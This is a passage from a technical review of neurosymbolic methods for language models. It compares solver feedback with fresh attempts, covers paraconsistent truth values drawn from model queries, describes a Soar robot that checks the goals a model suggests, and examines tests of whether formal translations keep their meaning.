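If each guess independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 15 is right is 54%. GPT-4 reached only 28% in the Game of 24, probably because it failed some puzzles on every attempt. Even so, 25 fresh guesses beat every kind of feedback on three of the four tasks. They also use fewer tokens per attempt, because the prompt doesn't grow.

Stechly and colleagues saw very little difference between the levels of feedback, but their own figures for ordinary Blocksworld contradict this. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% for 25 fresh guesses. A likely reason is that feedback on a planning error includes the missing condition. If the checker reports that a block can't move because another is on top, the next step is fairly obvious. Learning that an expression comes to 12 instead of 24 is much less helpful.

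### Counterexamples that contain the answer

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) reports the most impressive result for detailed feedback, from an audit of safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Hall and Eiers translated 64 requirements into formulas and wrote 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question, a solver checked the answer, and Claude could revise it up to five times.

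| Feedback after a rejected answer | Correct in the end | Wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Generic rejection | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| Violated requirements | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| Violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% | 97.1% |

All four versions allowed the same number of attempts, but this is a weak control for the benefit of extra guesses. Hall and Eiers set the randomness of Claude's answers to zero, so without feedback it would mostly have repeated the same answer. Five fresh answers with normal randomness would have been a fairer comparison.

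The counterexample also nearly gave away the answer. The solver looks for a situation that fits the question and obeys every requirement but conflicts with Claude's answer. Suppose the requirements call for an alarm when an infusion exceeds 400 mL, and Claude answers that no alarm is needed for such an infusion. The counterexample must obey the requirements, so its alarm is on. Claude could therefore correct its answer by copying the required actions from the counterexample. The result shows that Claude can use such a message, but not that it understood its mistake.

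In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) measured the effect of this kind of help. Two older, fairly small models played 50 short text-adventure games by writing plans of up to four commands. Each model had four attempts per game. The table shows how many games they won with each type of feedback on invalid commands.

| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
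|---|---|---|
| Basic error message | 14 | 8 |
| Position and text of the invalid command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus up to 12 valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Pointing to the mistake barely helped, while listing valid commands more than doubled the number of wins. In one game, the model tried to open a chest that was already open. The list included the command to take a spork from that chest, which the model needed to do to win. With the basic error message, doubling the number of attempts from four to eight did not increase wins. Qwen won four games in a subset of 15 either way.

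The last two rows of the table show that prose worked about as well as labelled fields, which is encouraging for a reasoner that communicates in English. Listing the alternatives is less widely useful, because a reasoner can do it only when the valid options are few and easy to compute. In such cases, the reasoner may be able to finish the task without the model.

### When the problem has no solution

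Telling a model only that its program has no solution can be harmful if the problem itself is impossible. Sarkar tested 77 problems, such as timetables, seating plans and graph colourings, 14 of which were impossible. A model wrote each problem as a logic program, and a solver looked for a solution. If the solver found that none existed, the model received either that verdict alone or a minimal core, meaning a minimal set of its own constraints that conflict. It could then revise its program up to three times.

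DeepSeek V3.2 ended up presenting a "solution" to 11 of the 14 impossible problems (79%) when given the bare verdict, but to only one (7%) when given the core. Gemma 4 31B never did so with either message.

One impossible problem was to colour four points, all linked to one another, with three colours so that linked points differed. When DeepSeek received only the verdict that no solution existed, it weakened its rule that linked points must differ, and the solver then returned a colouring in which two linked points matched. When DeepSeek received the unsatisfiable core, it kept the rule and correctly reported that there was no solution.

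Sarkar credits the core, but the message with the core also included an instruction to leave the program unchanged if the problem was genuinely impossible, an option the bare verdict did not offer. In the colouring example, the core contained only the obvious rule, so it gave DeepSeek very little information. The permission to give up may have made most of the difference. Adding the same permission to the bare verdict would have tested this.

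In another case the core was clearly informative. A model had written an impossible roster for six workers over five days. The core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and the limits on each worker's shifts. The model had made the staffing requirement too strict, and using the core, it corrected the error in one revision.

The solver didn't make the models more accurate overall. Gemma solved 98.7% of the problems by reasoning in writing, compared with 89.6% using the solver and cores. Almost all of the failures with the solver were in shift scheduling, where Gemma had trouble expressing rules that involve counting. DeepSeek gave no false solutions when it answered the impossible problems directly, so its false solutions came from the loop with bare verdicts.

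### Repairs that fix only one case

A counterexample is less useful when the answer has to cover many cases, as a *loop invariant* does. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop, and programmers use it to prove that the loop works. If a program counts from 0 to 10, "the count is between 0 and 10" is an invariant.

*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested whether models could repair 420 incorrect invariants. GPT-4o repaired 6% when it received the violated condition and 16% when it also received the values that caused the failure. Mistral Large repaired 4% and 7% respectively. In one case, an invariant failed when a variable n was −1. The model's revision worked for −1 but failed for −2, and the next revision failed for another value. Eventually the model returned to its first version and repeated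 the cycle.

Each counterexample rules out a wrong answer without showing what the right one looks like. *ExVerus* (2026) describes a system for repairing proofs about programs that uses several counterexamples together to help the model find a general fix. Akhond and colleagues didn't compare repair with the same number of fresh attempts, but GPT-4o found a correct invariant for 76% of the problems when given solved examples and 50 attempts at each.

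### Repairing or starting again

A feedback message usually includes the failed attempt, which can hurt more than the explanation helps. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated these two effects by giving models Lean theorems they had already failed to prove and varying the prompt's contents. The table shows how many theorems each model then proved within four attempts.

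| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B (167 theorems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 theorems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| The failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The failed proof and an error message from another theorem | 26 | 16 |
| The error message alone | 41 | 30 |
| An error message from another theorem, alone | 39 | 32 |

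Showing Qwen the failed proof cut its successes by more than half. Adding that proof's error message recovered most of the loss, but starting again did at least as well. When Qwen saw the error message without the proof, it did no better than with a message from an unrelated theorem.

Part of the problem seems to be that models copy their failed proofs. When the prompt included the model's own failed proof, Qwen reproduced it exactly in 17% of its attempts and DeepSeek-Prover in 61%. When the prompt instead contained a failed proof of a different theorem, both models copied their own earlier proof less than 2% of the time. Most of Qwen's recovery came from 50 theorems whose failed proofs used outdated Lean syntax, which an error message can easily identify.

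Repair had no advantage in longer runs either. On a separate set of 11 theorems, DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 24.5% of runs after 64 rounds of repair, compared with about 75% for 64 fresh attempts. For Qwen the figures were 44.5% and 62.8%, though with so few theorems that gap could be chance. Repair prompts also averaged over 9,000 tokens, compared with fewer than 150 for fresh attempts.

### Why the results disagree

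The table compares the studies on two points: whether they controlled for extra guesses, and whether the feedback revealed part of the answer.

| Study | Control for extra guesses | Answer revealed | Benefit of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues | Fresh guesses | Partly, in Blocksworld | Large in Blocksworld, none elsewhere |
| Hall and Eiers | Same number of attempts, but no randomness | Largely | Very large |
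| Ray and Goyal | Same number of attempts | Partly | Large, from the list of valid commands |
| Sarkar | Same number of attempts | No | Large for one model, on impossible problems |
| Akhond and colleagues | None | No | Small |
| Li and Li | Fresh guesses | No | None over starting again |

Much of the disagreement disappears in this comparison. The largest gains come from messages that reveal part of the answer, and feedback rarely improves on fresh guesses. Other studies leave the question open. *VeriFin* (2026), a paper on checking financial claims, turns unsatisfiable cores into feedback, but it compares one generic retry with up to three guided ones. *CAPRI* (2026) found that repeated feedback helped a model repair proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle, but could not separate the effect of the feedback from that of the additional attempts.

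Feedback can still beat restarting when both have the same limit on attempts. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that, on randomly generated grids, feedback added about 14 percentage points to the share of test cases that the plans verifiably covered. On the other groups of problems, restarting alone achieved most of the full method's improvement over a single attempt.

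Newer models might use detail better, but no study here gives old and new models the same task. Across the studies, newer models don't consistently do better. GPT-4 already used detail well in Blocksworld in 2024, and Ray and Goyal's small models made good use of the list of valid commands. The much newer Qwen3.6 gained nothing over a fresh start, although Li and Li had switched off the extended reasoning that might have helped it use the error messages.

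The type of mistake probably matters more. Fresh guesses help when a model's mistakes vary between attempts, but a model that misunderstands the problem the same way every time needs new information.

### Specifications that run but are wrong

Such repeated mistakes are common when a model translates a problem into formulas. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise 500 hard ProverQA questions three times each. The three versions gave different answers on only seven questions, yet about 23% of the model's first answers were wrong, so resampling could correct few of them.

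The solver's error messages couldn't help much either, because nearly all the wrong translations of logic and planning problems ran without an error. Vaccarino and colleagues therefore wrote a program, DRAGO, that checks whether names and types are consistent, whether the premises contradict one another, and whether the numbers of objects in the text and the formulas match. For our shop, it might report that the text mentions three employees and the formulas only two. A model then uses the finding to propose a correction.

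DRAGO keeps a correction only if, among other conditions, the new version runs and has fewer problems than the old one. These conditions matter because revision can also damage a correct translation. Revisions broke 1.3% of the correct translations with DRAGO, compared with 11.8% when a language model reviewed the translations instead.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two Claude models. The middle column shows what the percentage would be with a perfect judge that finds the right answer if any of three fresh attempts contains it.

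| Type of problem | One attempt | Best of three | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 78.6 | 81.3 | 88.8 |
| Constraint problems | 39.2 | 46.0 | 59.9 |
| Planning | 68.9 | 71.9 | 70.2 |

DRAGO allows only one round of repair, so extra guesses can't explain its lead on logic and constraint problems. This is the best evidence here that specific feedback helps, and none of that feedback depends on knowing the right answer. However, the scores on these problems count correct answers, and a faulty translation can produce a correct answer by luck.

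### Training a model to check as it reasons

In all these loops, the checker receives only a finished answer or program. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to check their work as they reason. The model writes a step in English, then a formal version of it as code. A program runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. For example, if the model has concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob, the result may show that this doesn't follow.

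The models first learned from examples. One language model wrote solutions, and another split them into steps, wrote code for each step and predicted what the code would output. A program then ran the code. If the output matched the prediction, the step went into the training set. If the difference was trivial, a model rewrote the English to fit the actual result. Steps with other mismatches were discarded. The models were then trained on harder questions with reinforcement learning, using up to four rounds of checking per question.

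Cao and colleagues compared this with training on the same data without the formal steps. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six tests of logic, mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | English only | English with formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 36.3 | 49.8 |
| Examples and reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 51.9 |

The comparison overstates the benefit of checking. The English-only version was weak, scoring below the standard Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (43.7). The other version could also run code during the tests, which helps with arithmetic as well as logic. SimpleTIR, a model of the same size trained to use code mainly for calculation, averaged 49.4, only 2.5 points below that version. It did much worse on the logic test KOR-Bench (37.0 against 51.0) but much better on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition (41.0 against 20.8).

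Cao and colleagues' reward formula scores only the final answer, the format and the use of the checker, so a false step does not lower the reward if the answer is right, although they describe their method as penalising faulty steps. When they required a formal verdict after every step, the models stopped doing simple sums and instead used a solver to prove that the total was correct, which lowered their mathematics scores. Letting the models choose when to check worked better.

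### What acceptance guarantees

An answer that a sound checker accepts satisfies the formulas the checker was given, but it can still be wrong if those formulas leave something out. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, but one program failed a hidden test. The loop had already stopped, so Qwen got no feedback about the failure. DRAGO has the same weakness, because a translation that omits a condition can still run without errors.

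A wrong formula can also make a checker accept almost anything. One of the dialysis requirements calls for an alarm if the venous pressure falls below a limit. Another, probably intended as guidance for setting that limit, became a formula under which the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so the emergency can't happen. A question about such a pressure drop would contradict the formulas, and since anything follows from a contradiction, the solver would accept the answer that no alarm is needed. Hall and Eiers's audit flagged the alarm requirement, but only as redundant, so a person would still have to recognise the danger. A reasoner can avoid this error by checking that the situation in the question is possible before it checks the answer.

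## When the reasoner puts questions to the model

The reasoner can run the derivation itself and turn to the model only for facts, instead of checking the model's answers. Suppose its records contain the cash rule and the fact that Carla is an employee. To conclude that somebody supervises Carla, it still needs HandlesCash(carla), which is not in its records. It can put that formula into words and send it to a language model.

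Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) formalize this arrangement in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, which extends their 2025 conference paper. The model judges only *atomic* formulas, which apply one predicate to one or more names and contain no "and", "or", "not" or quantifier, and the reasoner does the rest.

### Two questions about each fact

A verbalisation function, δ, turns the atomic formula into text. The reasoner then sends the text in two separate prompts. One asks whether the model can verify the claim, and the other whether it can refute it. The program repeats each prompt three times and takes the majority answer. The two results form a pair, which is the formula's truth value:

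| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Truth value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | ⟨t, f⟩ | The model supports the claim |
| No | Yes | ⟨f, t⟩ | The model rejects it |
| Yes | Yes | ⟨t, t⟩ | A *glut*: evidence on both sides |
| No | No | ⟨f, f⟩ | A *gap*: evidence on neither side |

An f in the first position means only that the model did not verify the claim, so ⟨f, f⟩ does not mean "false". Each position can also hold a third value, e (undefined), for a reply that never arrives or does not follow the instructions. That makes nine possible pairs, but e never occurred in the experiments.

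In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. A prompt that allowed only "true" or "false" would have hidden this.

### Why a contradiction doesn't prove everything

In classical logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose the reasoner accepts both "Carla handles cash" and "Carla does not handle cash". It can derive "Carla handles cash or the shop is on fire" from the first statement. The second statement rules out the first half of that sentence, so the reasoner can conclude that the shop is on fire.

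Allen and colleagues use AC (analytic containment), a *paraconsistent* logic, which means that it blocks this kind of argument. Negation swaps the two places of a pair. "A or B" is verified if either part is verified, and refuted if both parts are refuted, provided that neither part is undefined. An inference is valid if its conclusion is verified whenever all its premises are.

Let "Carla handles cash" be ⟨t, t⟩ and "The shop is on fire" be ⟨f, t⟩. Then the premises "Carla handles cash or the shop is on fire" and "Carla does not handle cash" are both ⟨t, t⟩. Both premises are verified but the conclusion, "The shop is on fire", is not, so the last step of the argument is invalid.

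This protection also rules out ordinary inferences. From "Ana or Carla is on the till" and "Ana is not on the till", people conclude that Carla is. That argument has the same form as the one about the fire, so AC blocks it too, even when nothing contradictory is known about Ana.

### Medication rules with deliberate mistakes

To demonstrate the method, Allen and colleagues wrote a knowledge base with 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. They made some of the rules false, including that all benzodiazepines are non-addictive and that all NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, are safe for the heart. The reasoner derived 712 new facts and sent each one to GPT-4o to be checked.

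| Derived fact | GPT-4o's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sedative(valium) | ⟨t, f⟩ | Agreement |
| Nonaddictive(valium) | ⟨f, t⟩ | Glut |
| Analgesic(ibuprofen) | ⟨t, f⟩ | Agreement |
| Cardiosafe(ibuprofen) | ⟨f, t⟩ | Glut |
| Cardiosafe(aspirin) | ⟨f, f⟩ | Gap |

The glut about Valium arises because the rules support the claim that it is nonaddictive and GPT-4o rejects that claim, not because GPT-4o contradicted itself. The reasoner records the refutation under a separate predicate, Nonaddictive*, so both statements can stay in the knowledge base. Aspirin produced a gap because it protects the heart in some patients and causes bleeding in others, and the predicate doesn't specify which patients it covers.

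The reasoner found 92 gluts. They included all 25 opioids, which a false rule had classified as non-addictive, and 11 beta-blockers wrongly listed as safe in asthma. An ordinary consistency check would have missed these mistakes, because the rules don't contradict one another.

The example is weaker evidence for the paraconsistent logic. A simple program could have found the same conflicts by listing every derived fact that GPT-4o rejected. The logic becomes useful when the reasoner has to continue with the conflicts unresolved. Allen and colleagues leave a comparison with classical reasoning to future work, and they don't report how many false conclusions GPT-4o failed to catch.

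### How to word the question

Atomic formulas avoid many of the ambiguities of longer sentences because they have no quantifiers to reorder and no "and" or "or" to group. Their names and predicates can still be ambiguous. Allen and colleagues describe three ways to implement δ.

The simplest method is to send the model the raw formula, such as Nonaddictive(valium), as the medication program does. This needs no translation, but the model has to infer what the symbols mean. It can probably interpret Treats(aspirin, headache), but may not be able to interpret a label like rxn_4521. The model can also misread the order of the arguments. Supervises(dana, ana) could mean that Dana supervises Ana or the reverse, and the formula doesn't show which convention the programmer chose.

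A template such as "X supervises Y" settles the order and can expand an abbreviation, provided that the template itself is right.

If a language model writes the sentence instead, it might turn Nonaddictive(valium) into "Valium is not addictive when taken briefly". The model that answers the question could reasonably judge that sentence true, and the reasoner would then store the answer for Nonaddictive(valium), which is a much broader claim.

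Allen and colleagues don't test the three against one another. Templates seem the best choice for most reasoners, since a person can check them in advance.

Rewording a question doesn't help if the model lacks the fact. The model can judge whether Valium is addictive, but not whether "compound7" is or whether Carla handles cash. The proper answer to the last two questions is ⟨f, f⟩. Allen and colleagues suggest that δ could also retrieve relevant documents and add them to the prompt. For the question about Carla, the document would be this week's staff list.

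### How often the answers are right

Allen and colleagues tested the two-question method on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA, which contains expert-written science questions, and SimpleQA, which contains short factual ones. Half of the proposed answers in these pairs were wrong. The prompts contained ordinary questions and answers, so the test doesn't measure how well models understand verbalised formulas.

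The three larger models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, and the three smaller ones were GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. The scores are macro F1, which averages the results for right and wrong answers (1 is perfect). For comparison, the same models also judged each pair with a single true-or-false prompt.

| Benchmark | Models | Score with two questions | Share given a definite verdict | Score with one question |
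|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

The two-question scores are about six points higher on average, but they leave out every glut and gap. If we treat the score as a rough share of correct verdicts, the larger models judged 43 out of 100 SimpleQA pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and gave no verdict on the other 42. With one question, they judged about 66 correctly and 34 wrongly. Asking two questions therefore avoids many errors but also loses many correct answers. A fairer baseline would also let the one-question method abstain, for instance when its three samples disagree.

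About 30% of all results were gluts, and many of these seem to come from the prompts. GPT-4o gave a glut for 5.8% of the SimpleQA pairs with short prompts, and for 56.0% with longer prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis. The longer refutation prompt tells the model to build a case that the answer is wrong, and the longer verification prompt tells it not to look for faults. A model that follows both instructions will often argue both for and against the same answer. Allen and colleagues instead attribute gluts to real inconsistency in the models' knowledge, which no verbalisation could fix.

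These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably score higher. The effect of one-sided prompts is worth retesting on any new model.

### What the theorem guarantees

In the paper's title, "sound and complete" describes the reasoner's rules. An *interpretation* assigns a truth value to every atomic formula. The rules are *sound* if everything they derive is verified in every interpretation where the premises are verified. They are *complete* if they can derive everything that is verified in all those interpretations.

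In 2021, the logician Thomas Ferguson, a co-author of the paper, proved both properties for ordinary interpretations of AC. The new theorem extends them to interpretations in which a language model supplies the values. The proof is short. Whatever the model answers, the result is an assignment that AC already allowed, and any allowed assignment could be a stored set of a model's answers. The two kinds of interpretation therefore make the same inferences valid.

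This argument does not require the model's answers to be true. The theorem would still hold if we replaced them with coin flips and stored each result. It guarantees that a conclusion follows from the premises, including any facts the model has added to them. If the model wrongly verifies that Carla handles cash, the reasoner will validly derive that somebody supervises Carla.

The paper lists faithful verbalisation among the theorem's assumptions, but Allen and colleagues wrote to the journal's editors that soundness and completeness hold regardless of how good the verbalisation is. The proof supports their claim, because it requires only that each question produce a truth value, and a badly worded question still produces one, even though it is wrong.

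### Queries, caching and the spread of errors

The proof requires each formula to keep the same value throughout a derivation, but a language model may answer the same question differently the second time. The program therefore caches the first answer and reuses it, even if it is wrong. If new evidence casts doubt on a cached answer, the program can clear it and ask again, but somebody has to notice the problem.

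Each fact takes six calls to the model, three for each of two prompts. The 712 derived facts in the medication example took 4,272 calls and 463 seconds, while applying the rules took 0.006 seconds. A further check of the whole knowledge base brought the total to just under 13 minutes. Allen and colleagues estimate that sending 50 calls at a time would reduce the 463 seconds to under 10. A reasoner could also make fewer calls by querying the model only about facts that would change its conclusion.

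A glut or gap marks a fact as doubtful, but nothing marks a confident mistake, which can trigger one rule after another. If three quarters of the model's definite answers are right and errors are independent, there is only a 42% chance that all three answers behind a conclusion are right. Most facts in a working system are probably easier than the benchmark questions, but the reasoner's audit trail should still show which facts came from the model. Allen and colleagues haven't measured how errors affect the final conclusions.

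### A kitchen robot that asks for goals

Earlier research used a language model to supply goals as well as facts. *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent built in Soar for a simulated office robot. Soar is a *cognitive architecture*, a general framework for agents that reason, plan and learn. The agent combined a language model's replies with human instruction and its own planning.

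The agent in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) also tests the replies before using them. A user tells a simulated one-armed robot to tidy the kitchen. When the robot sees a mug in the dish rack and doesn't know where it belongs, the agent fills in a prompt template with the task, the robot's location and the object it has seen. Two worked examples in the prompt show the expected form of the answer, "The goal is that …".

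GPT-3's most likely answer for the mug was that it should be in the dishwasher, with the dishwasher turned on. The agent also collected less likely continuations, which gave it 13 possible goals. It simulated using each one and checked for words it couldn't interpret, objects it couldn't see, and actions the robot couldn't perform. Only four goals passed. For a failed goal, the agent could send a correction such as "No. Cannot see a cabinet." and ask again. GPT-4 then chose among the acceptable goals.

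The table shows the percentage of goals achieved without human help, as the researchers added each stage.

| Method | Tidy kitchen | Store groceries | Organise office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template prompt only | 52.5 | 66.7 | 35.7 |
| More candidate answers | 50.0 | 66.7 | 21.4 |
| Candidates, with checks and repair | 77.5 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| The same, with GPT-4 choosing | 77.5 | 94.4 | 92.9 |

Without the checks, collecting more answers didn't help, because most were unusable (over 70% for the kitchen, 58% for the groceries and 85% for the office). Having GPT-4 choose from unchecked answers didn't help either. The full method used more than three times as many tokens as the template alone. Kirk and colleagues ran it ten times per task and found little variation, but they report a single run for each method in the table.

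The agent couldn't learn from the checks what the user wanted. Two of the four acceptable goals put the mug in the dishwasher, which is sensible for a dirty mug, but the user regarded mugs in the dish rack as clean. When the researchers told GPT-4 that dishes on the table or counter were dirty and gave it two similar hints, the kitchen score rose to 92.5%. When a user could approve or reject each proposed goal, the scores on all three tasks reached 100%. The user needed 127 words for the kitchen, compared with 403 when supervising the template-only version.

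The agent also remembered how to do each task. When asked to repeat a task after training with a user, it completed the whole task without calling the model. Like Allen and colleagues' cache, this avoids repeated questions, but here a person had approved the goals before the agent stored what it learned.

The scores are out of date because GPT-3 is several generations old. A current model would probably suggest fewer impossible goals, especially if the prompt listed everything the robot could see and do. It would still need some way to learn the user's preferences.

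The same group later gave the model a larger role. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (2024), Wray, Kirk and Laird had the model turn a description of a class of problems into a semi-formal specification for an existing reasoning system. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a Soar agent that uses a model for common-sense knowledge and for translation in both directions, but reports that little of the integration was complete.

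## Turning the model's reply back into logic

A reasoner can't use a model's reply until a program has translated it into formulas. Lenat and Marcus reported an early attempt to have GPT-3 write a question in CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. GPT-3 produced eleven lines that included a blue object, Paris and the right date, with every bracket in place. Cyc's staff were amazed at first, but then noticed that the formula had the date touching the blue object. Nothing in the formula stood for "you", and several predicates had the wrong name or the wrong number or type of arguments.

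A translation can fail in three ways. Suppose the model replies "Carla handles cash", which should become HandlesCash(carla).

| Error | Faulty translation | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | HandlesCash(carla | A parser |
| Vocabulary | CashHandler(carla) | The reasoner's list of predicates |
| Meaning | HandlesCash(ana) | Only a comparison with the sentence |

GPT-3's brackets were fine, but it made errors of vocabulary and meaning.

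Syntax errors are now the least serious of the three problems. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) surveys the remedies. A program can return the parser's error message to the model, or restrict the model at every step to tokens that keep the formula grammatical.

Vocabulary errors are harder to avoid when the model has to invent the predicates. "Every student passed some exam" could use a relation between students and exams, a single predicate PassedSomeExam, or a third version that includes grades. None of these is wrong, but a reasoner that stores PassedSomeExam can't later record which exam a student passed. A reasoner that already has predicates can send the model a list of them, with a description of each in words. Brunello and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning models translate well into a given vocabulary.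 The descriptions can also settle questions that the names leave open. If the list defines HandlesCash(x) as "x takes or counts cash at work, including on the till", the model can translate "Carla covers the till on Saturdays" using HandlesCash(Carla).

### Valid code with the wrong meaning

Lean finds syntax errors and many vocabulary errors when it compiles a statement. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors remain after that. Eight systems translated statements from four university mathematics textbooks into Lean, and most of the systems worked on the full set of 227. If a translation compiled, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compared it with the original, and it passed only if both models gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

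The best of the eight was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could request drafts, search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. It produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements and passed the faithfulness test for 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and a majority judged 54 of them wrong and 13 faithful. An expert also checked 70 of the accepted translations and confirmed 67. If we correct for both kinds of mistake in the test, about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful.

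The gap between the share of translations that compiled and the share that passed ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points across the eight systems. A small gap isn't always a good sign, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest but only about 29% of its translations compiled.

One of the agent's errors concerned a set of square matrices that is closed under products and inverses. The textbook states that such a set contains the identity matrix, implicitly assuming that every matrix in it has an inverse. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's Lean version without containing the identity, so the Lean version is false. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers still gave it 10 out of 10.

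Lean's error messages helped the agent, but they also widened the gap between how many translations compiled and how many passed. When GPT-5.2 had no other tools, adding the messages raised the share that compiled from 23.8% to 89.4% and the share that passed from 19.8% to 56.0%. The number of translations that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. With error messages available, 82.9% of translations passed when the agent needed one or two steps, compared with 11.5% when it needed 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the long repairs may not have caused all of this drop.

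Zhang and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt and no tools. The models' translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. Two recent models then reviewed the 54 rejected translations and found real errors in only four. Most of the other rejections were mistakes by GPT-5.2, which in one case scored essentially identical translations 10 and 2.

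We should expect this when translators improve and the judge doesn't. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. Then 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% of the translations are unfaithful.

The newer models' true success rate is therefore probably above 83%, but nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, so it assessed its own work. Both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

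### How meaning drifts

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, call these changes of meaning semantic drift and sort them into four classes, including swapped quantifiers, dropped hypotheses and changed types. In a pilot study of 400 machine translations, the four classes covered 94% of the drift that people found.

A translation into Lean can change a theorem's meaning by swapping its quantifiers. One example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) A faithful Lean version states that the set contains a point x where the function's value is at least as high as at every other point. With the quantifiers swapped, the statement becomes "for every point y there is a point x where the function's value is at least as high as at y". This is trivially true, because x can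 be y itself, so it doesn't express the theorem.

A dropped hypothesis is easier to miss. The faithful version must require the set to be nonempty, since an empty set has no point at which to attain anything. The English theorem omits this condition, so a word-for-word translation is false.

To detect drift, Mohammad and Sheikh have a language model write *probes*, statements that should follow from the English original, should imply it, or should do neither. The program formalises the probes and uses Lean to test how each relates to the proposed translation. For the cash rule, a useful probe would be "If Ana and Carla are employees who handle cash, the same person supervises both." This follows from the version that requires a single supervisor for everyone, but not from the rule itself.

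The table shows the percentage of drifted translations that four tests detected, with the overall rate of false alarms at about 3% or less.

| Test | Swapped quantifiers | Dropped hypothesis | Changed type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement compile? | 7 | 5 | 31 |
| Can Lean prove it? | 46 | 62 | 18 |
| Does a language model judge it faithful? | 74 | 67 | 42 |
| Do the probes give the expected results? | 94 | 93 | 66 |

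This test favoured the probes because a program had created the drifted translations with fixed rules, such as swapping two quantifiers, and the researchers had designed the probes to expose exactly those changes. On 384 translations written by a language model, the probes' lead over the language-model judge was smaller but still clear. The probes' agreement with experts was 0.77 and the judge's was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.81. The probes must also be formalised, so a mistranslated probe can raise a false alarm or hide a real error.

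### Checking a formula against a grammar

FOL-Proof, which Clark and Katz released in November 2026, keeps language models out of the verdict altogether. It receives an English sentence and the formula that a model has written for it, and works as follows:

1. A parser checks the formula for syntax errors, stray variables and inconsistent use of predicates.
2. The English Resource Grammar, a large hand-written grammar, analyses the sentence. Each analysis leaves open which quantifier or negation governs the others.
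3. Another program lists the possible arrangements.
4. Fixed rules turn each arrangement into a formula, called a reading, and skip any construction they don't cover.
5. The program matches the names in the model's formula with those in the reading. It can match "saw" with "see", but it doesn't recognise synonyms.
6. Z3 tests whether the model's formula and the reading are equivalent, by looking for a situation in which they differ.

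FOL-Proof certifies the formula if it is equivalent to at least one reading. It rejects the formula if it completes the search and finds no match. It abstains if the search is too large, the grammar fails, or Z3 runs out of time.

We can try this on a shorter form of the cash rule, "Every cashier has a supervisor." The grammar should give two readings:

∀x(Cashier(x) → ∃y(Supervisor(y) ∧ Has(x,y)))

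∃y(Supervisor(y) ∧ ∀x(Cashier(x) → Has(x,y)))

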